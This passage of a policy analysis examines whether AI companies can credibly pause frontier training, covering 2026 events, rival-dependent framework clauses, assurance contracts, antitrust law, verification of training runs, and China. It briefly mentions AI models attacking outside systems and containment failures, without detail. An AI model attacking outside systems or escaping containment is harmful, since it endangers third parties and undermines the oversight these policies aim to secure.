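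OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, quote Altman as saying it would be "ill-advised" to go public now, and that he was happy to do the necessary safety work as a private company. Geo News' *OpenAI shelves public listing amid increasing warnings* (2026) reported that he felt no pressure to list. Safety may not be the whole reason for the delay. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO*, points to rising computing costs, mounting losses and volatile valuations. OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030. Counting the full value of a delayed listing as a cost of halting would therefore be a mistake.

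### How rivals, investors and the White House reacted

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not announce a pause of its own in August. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require one as long as it kept to the safeguards in its risk report. In its headline on OpenAI's announcement, Axios wrote that the company had blinked first, as if halting meant losing a contest. A company that expects such headlines has one more reason to halt quietly, or to conclude that it doesn't need to halt.

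Anthropic then disclosed around 1 September that it had also paused some training. The two pauses may well have overlapped without either company knowing about the other's. If so, secrecy led each company to overestimate the competitive pressure it faced and how much ground it would lose by pausing.

Investors' reaction is hard to isolate because OpenAI was private and had no daily share price. Anthropic evidently didn't think that calling for slower progress would ruin its own listing. Karpf noted that when Amodei published his September essay, the company was preparing to go public, had just had two profitable quarters and was leading the race. It went ahead with its offering. But a long halt across the industry would also cost money for many people who own no shares in the companies that halted. Axios reported in July that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market was tied to expectations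 about AI.

Keeping its researchers was one reason for OpenAI to halt. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would leave without a pause. A company losing staff this way might lose more by carrying on than by stopping for two weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) also reported Altman's view that focusing more on safety would have downsides, but that they were worth accepting to maintain confidence in US AI companies.

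The White House reacted mildly to OpenAI's first delay. An official told Axios only that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. Proposals to slow the whole industry met more resistance. In September, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition, the profit motive and pushback from President Trump as obstacles to coordinated pacing. It also reported that the White House didn't want the US to lose its edge over China. The government seems to have tolerated a company slowing one of its own models, but that is weak evidence of how it would treat a long halt by a market leader.

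### Does it help to halt alone?

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it argued that if a careful company stops, less careful ones will set the pace. In a statement quoted in Downes's commentary on Amodei's essay, Anthropic also said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider debate that is missing.

That argument works only when a halt outlasts the company's lead and the company that takes over is less careful. Companies are poor judges of whether a rival is less careful, because each can see its own precautions far better than its rivals'. They can also overrate their own precautions, as Anthropic may have done in its August statement. A company that is already behind has no lead to give up. When the leader stops, the others may also slow down a little, since Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

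Many US companies and officials worry most about China, whose open models are catching up. If Chinese developers are several months behind, a two-week halt in California will not put them in front. The worry about China is a much stronger argument against a year-long halt.

The case for halting alone is that it can be a believable warning. A company that gives up revenue or part of its lead shows that it takes the danger of AI seriously, whereas anyone can publish an essay about it. In later work, Fearon distinguished two ways a leader can make a signal credible. They can "tie hands" by making a promise that would be damaging to break, or "sink costs" by immediately spending something they can't get back. A published commitment to stop ties a company's hands, while a halt under way sinks costs, so even people who no longer trust the company's promises have some reason to believe its warning.

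Outsiders can't tell from the cost of a halt alone what the company is worried about. They might suspect that it needed time to fix its security anyway, or that it had run into technical trouble. A short story published online in spring 2026 prompted a useful debate about this. In the story, which is written as a news report, Anthropic pauses the training of new models with no restart date and explains only that its safety techniques aren't yet adequate. AI-related shares then lose more than $800 billion in two days, and five governments quickly call for emergency talks.

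All of this is fiction, and several readers found the governments' reaction implausible. One argued that a pause has failed if it leaves everyone asking why the company paused, because rivals will stop only if the company publishes evidence that frightens their own experts too. The reader compared an unexplained pause to the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in 2023. The board produced no convincing evidence against him, and he was back within days.

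Another reader described a halt that might work better. Anthropic would first use its lead to try every fix it could think of. If they all failed, it would ask AISI and METR to check its evidence, and then show rival companies and Congress that nobody else had a solution either. The story's author replied that the story was meant to challenge the idea that a pause by one company would achieve nothing. That idea deserves to be challenged, but the story can't show whether it is true, because its author chose how everyone reacted.

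The events of 2026 mostly support the readers who asked for evidence. In September, Amodei said he had changed his mind about slowing down because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and because of the Hugging Face attack. He cited METR's investigation of the attack and did not list OpenAI's pause as a reason. He, Altman and Elon Musk also called for slower progress soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, which suggests that a personal sacrifice can draw attention. But Amodei could point to a documented attack to explain why other companies should act as if it had happened to them. A company that halts over something secret would have to give outsiders similar evidence. If publishing that evidence would help attackers or rivals, the company could show it to a government body that is allowed to see it and to state publicly whether the concern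 is justified.

### The race to the top

Amodei has a more optimistic view of competition. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company adopts a responsible practice and succeeds commercially, and its rivals copy it. He doesn't mean racing to build safe AI before someone else builds dangerous AI. The pressure to copy comes largely from recruits who turn rivals down for a more responsible company, and sometimes from customers and the media. He believes the leading company can do this most effectively, so it has a safety reason as well as a commercial one to stay ahead.

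One example came in September, when Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ABC News reported that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. The example also shows the limits of the theory. Giving evaluators desks, laptops and access to data costs a large company very little, whereas a company that halts for four months could lose first place. In the worked example, halting alone for four months would make commercial sense only if the recruits and goodwill it attracted were worth at least $4.8 billion.

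Rivals don't copy every cautious decision. When OpenAI postponed its listing, Berkowitz and Phifer wrote that the move put pressure on Amodei, who had called for slower development the same day. Anthropic continued with its own offering. Postponing it would have matched a rival's expensive show of caution, though delaying a listing isn't in itself a safety practice.

Competition for recruits could still make short halts more attractive, since even a few dozen researchers can matter a great deal to an AI company. But recruits can favour a company for halting only if they know it halted and can tell whether it had a good reason. A company that wanted its rivals to copy its halts would have to announce them while they were happening and explain the cause in enough detail for researchers elsewhere to ask whether their own employers had the same problem.

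## Making a halt depend on what rivals do

A company that can't sustain a halt alone for long can make its promise depend on what its competitors do. Such a rival clause may let the company relax its safeguards when competitors are careless, or require it to do more when they are careful. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have all published such clauses, and most of them make halting less likely.

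### The clauses at four companies

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase it. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The duty to announce is a good defence against quiet erosion, but the last condition ties OpenAI's minimum to the other developer's safeguards, however weak they are.

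Google DeepMind considers a model's risk relative to competitors' models. In version 2.0 of its framework, it also warned that it might not adopt its recommended safeguards unless other developers adopted similar ones. Outsiders would struggle to notice the effect of comparing risk with competitors' models, because the comparison influences the company's judgement of each model without changing any published rule.

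Meta's "uniquely enable" test doesn't mention competitors but has a similar effect, because the clause would no longer apply if any of them released a comparable model.

Anthropic's provisions, in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), are the most detailed and cover three situations. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the threshold for automated research.

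| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
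| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic therefore promises to delay when it is far ahead or when all its competitors are careful, but not when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous. It also concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

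Anthropic may be in that gap now. Its November finding on automated research suggests that it has or will soon have a highly capable model. If the leading US companies are as close together as Amodei thinks, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. After the containment failures of 2026, it would also struggle to show that every competitor can make a strong argument for safety. So probably neither promise to delay applies to its next model. Anthropic delayed that model anyway, which the appendix allows but does not require.

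The first promise is defensible because it covers the situation in which Anthropic could most easily halt and would be most likely to keep its word. But it does not quantify "significant", and it lapses as soon as the company's own belief about its lead changes.

### How three companies can loosen one another's limits

Suppose three companies each plan to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Each intends to block 99 percent of dangerous requests. Company A may weaken its safeguards if a competitor's are weaker, as long as it stays more protective than that competitor. Company B judges its risk relative to its competitors. Company C stops only if its model would enable a catastrophe that no other model would.

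1. A releases its model first and blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests.
2. C reasons that A's model already has the ability, so its own would not uniquely enable anything. It releases a model that blocks only 80 percent.
3. B compares itself with C and decides that 85 percent is good enough.
4. A confirms that C has raised the risk, announces an adjustment and drops to 90 percent.

Each company has followed its own framework, yet the share of dangerous requests that get through has risen from 1 percent to 10 percent at A, 15 percent at B and 20 percent at C. The increase began with a careful release. A can argue that its change made little difference, since an attacker could have used C's model instead. That is true on the day A makes the change, but if C later improves its safeguards, A has no duty to restore its own.

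The small increases also add up. Suppose each company may release a model if it adds no more than 10 percent to the existing risk. After four releases by each of the three companies, the risk can reach 1.1^12, or about 3.1, times its original level, although every company can truthfully claim to have added only a little. Measuring each addition against the risk on a fixed date would prevent this. The companies could also make every adjustment expire after 90 days unless they justified it again.

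Clauses that commit a company to matching more careful competitors have a different problem. If all three companies adopted Anthropic's second promise, each would delay only if it had strong evidence that the other two were careful. They would have good reason to stay careful once they all were, but if none of them was, no company would have to go first.

### A halt that starts once enough companies have signed

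An assurance contract solves the problem of going first. Companies sign a promise to halt under certain conditions, but it binds none of them until enough have signed. Crowdfunding works the same way, since backers pay only if a project reaches its target. In the previous section's invented example, a four-month halt costs a company $4.8 billion if its rival carries on but leaves it $2.2 billion better off if the rival halts too. That company could sign without fear of stopping alone.

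The number of signatures required for an agreement to take effect matters greatly. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by all 44 listed countries, so each has a veto, and the treaty is still not in force. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55 percent of the industrialised group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took effect in 2005 without the United States, then the largest emitter. An AI contract could likewise require signatures from only some developers, for example four of the five largest in the US, but a leader that stayed out could use the halt to extend its lead.

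The signatories would need a shared trigger, or they could agree to halt and then disagree about when to do it. An event would be easier to agree on than a capability threshold, because the companies use different tests and internal measurements. For instance, they might agree that if any signatory's model attacks an outside system, all of them will pause reinforcement learning on comparable models for two weeks.

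They would also need proof that the others had stopped. In the same example, the four-month halt is worthwhile only if the company is at least 69 percent sure that its rivals will follow. The checks have to be better when more companies sign. If one cheat is enough to do all the damage and companies cheat independently, each rival must be about 83 percent likely to comply when there are two rivals, and 93 percent likely when there are five.

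The last requirement is either a penalty for cheating or a rule that lets the other companies resume if one cheats. A fine would have to be very large. If a company could gain $7 billion by secretly continuing for four months and had a 50 percent chance of being caught, only a fine above $14 billion would deter it. Letting the others resume can deter cheating without so large a fine, because it limits what the cheat gains. If inspectors catch the cheat after a month and the others restart at once, it has gained one month's progress, worth $0.5 billion in this example unless that is enough to change which company is first. Companies might restart on a rumour, so the right to resume should depend on an outside inspector's finding.

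### What the agreements of 2026 contain

Five attempts at a common slowdown came out between July and November 2026. None of them commits a signatory to stop anything, or attaches a penalty or an exit rule to a halt.

| Attempt | What it commits anyone to | How others could check | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nothing, since it is a request to the US government | No means | None |
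| Endorsements of 12 September | Nothing specific | No means | None |
| Amodei's second and third steps, September | Nothing yet, since they are proposals to companies and governments | Evaluators inside companies, with checks between countries unresolved | A proposed speed limit |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | The outside auditor | None |
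| Paris Call, 9 November | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Partly, through the testing | None |

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for a deliberate slowdown. It does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios reported that Altman said to reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Endorsing it required little of them. But John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a good reason for signing, which was to establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. He also wanted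 them to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

The endorsements of 12 September added to that common knowledge. They came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed early in the afternoon. In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. None of these endorsements specified how much slower development should be. In a prisoner's dilemma everyone wants the others to slow down, so public agreement on that point is weak evidence of what any company will do. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic partly did so eleven weeks later, when it announced its pre-training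 delay.

Amodei's plan has the most substance. His second step is for companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and his third is to extend coordination to authoritarian governments. ABC News reported that he ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

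Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei's November proposals would legally require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to improve the next, while Anthropic is waiting 14 days on its own. A 60-day wait would limit a company to about six generations of models a year and a 90-day wait to about four, compared with 26 under Anthropic's own rule. The difference between Anthropic's wait and the proposed legal one gives a rough idea of how much longer a company may be willing to stop when its rivals must stop too.

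The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of the industry. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), a board committee at each company should make sure that staff fix the problems auditors find. But a company does not have to stop the affected work in the meantime, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and planned to name someone to oversee it. The Associated Press noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies were already doing some of what the accord calls for or had promised to. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center told the news agency that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between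 developers would reduce the risks.

Still, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to negotiate a shared trigger. They have also accepted outside auditors, who could confirm that each had stopped.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is weaker on both counts. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported that it sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The call's most useful part is the promise to share alerts about serious incidents, because a company can't respond to an incident at a rival unless it hears about it. OpenAI's proposal later that month for shared capability limits came closer to a stopping point but didn't specify the first limit.

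### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

An assurance contract between competitors might be illegal. US antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and an agreement to delay new products looks very much like one. A company that halts on its own has made no such agreement, even if its rival halts for the same reason in the same week. Uncoordinated halts therefore carry less antitrust risk than coordinated ones, although companies need coordination to sustain a long halt.

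Companies that agree to halt together may break antitrust law even if their motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Regulators also have reason to distrust joint slowdowns. In 1969 US carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. The carmakers in both cases were accused of holding back a safeguard, whereas an AI halt would hold back the dangerous product. However, a company's lawyers could not be sure that a court would accept this distinction.

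Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". ABC News reported that Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption or new legislation before addressing safety. They can both be right, since companies can usually set technical standards together, share warnings about security flaws and ask the government for a law. Legal difficulties begin when companies agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them.

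*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". A broad exemption would be dangerous, because companies could use it to agree on prices or keep out smaller rivals. A narrow one could cover only halts after a defined trigger, with a government official present at the talks, a public record and an expiry date. The Defense Production Act is a precedent. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the president has approved for national defence. It is unclear whether an AI halt would qualify. A law that imposed the same halt on every company would avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything.

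### Checking a rival's training runs

Inspectors can fairly easily check a company that cooperates. Embedded evaluators could confirm that a run had stopped and tell the other signatories only whether it had. Rivals would then not receive the detailed information about each other's capabilities that, in the race model, makes companies take more risks.

Checking is harder when the inspector can't trust the company's records. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they held, and the developer would record how it had trained the model. An inspector would then rerun parts of the recorded training to see whether it could have produced those weights. Someone would also have to track where the chips were, so that a developer could not train on hidden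 ones.

Suppose a company secretly uses 1 percent of its declared chips for training. If an inspector checks random samples of chip activity and always recognises training, 300 samples give a 95 percent chance of catching it, by the same 3/n rule that applies to clean safety trials. But sampling declared chips can't reveal training in an undeclared data centre, however many samples the inspector takes.

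Large data centres are hard to hide, because they need hundreds of megawatts of power and are visible to satellites. But satellite images don't show what the chips are doing. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, since much of the work in both is a model producing text and actions. A company could claim to have halted training while its chips stayed just as busy. As training gets more efficient, inspectors would also have to watch ever smaller sites.

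Amodei compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. The two superpowers could count each other's missile silos from space, but neither the US nor China can count the other's training runs that way. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed a statement that the world lacks the tools for a deliberate slowdown, which suggests that none of their employers is using a finished method.

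### China and open-weight models

Even a perfectly enforced halt among US companies would have a time limit. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" of US companies over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If US companies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. This applies the reasoning in Anthropic's first promise to delay to a whole country.

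The limit may be looser than it sounds, because Chinese developers also learn from US models. Suppose the US lead is L months and a share s of China's progress depends on copying the leaders, for instance by training on their models' answers. A US halt then shrinks the lead by only 1 − s months for every month it lasts, and the longest halt that keeps the lead is

T = L/(1 − s)

With a six-month lead, US companies could halt for six months if China copied nothing, or twelve if half its progress came from copying. Nobody has a good estimate of this share, s, and it would probably fall during a long halt as less remained to copy. Stricter chip controls could also allow a longer halt by slowing China directly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Amodei supports three bills to that end. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the US has enough of an advantage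 to take reasonable precautions.

But those controls may make an agreement with China harder to reach. Amodei wants the US to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and Chinese officials could reasonably see this as a request to slow down while they are behind. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported in September that China had called the campaign a "Cold War tactic". Berkowitz found no sign then that anyone in China was having a similar change of heart. But by November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that runaway AI progress could threaten human survival. The US and China have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not itself halt AI development, but both countries would need that kind of information for a shared trigger based on incidents.

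Open-weight models also limit what a halt can achieve, because nobody can recall one after people have downloaded it. If open models are six months behind, anyone may be able to download a dangerous capability six months after US companies agree to hold it back. The delay still helps if defenders use the time, for example to fix the software flaws that the held-back models have found. The delay could last longer if the developers of open models joined the halt or depended heavily on copying the leaders. The blogger Willison notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on large-scale copying of this kind but says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

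The same lag weakens clauses that depend on rivals. Once an open model can do what a company's model does, the company's model no longer "uniquely" enables anything, and its extra risk relative to competitors looks small. A company whose halt depends on such a test could wait about six months for the condition to lapse.
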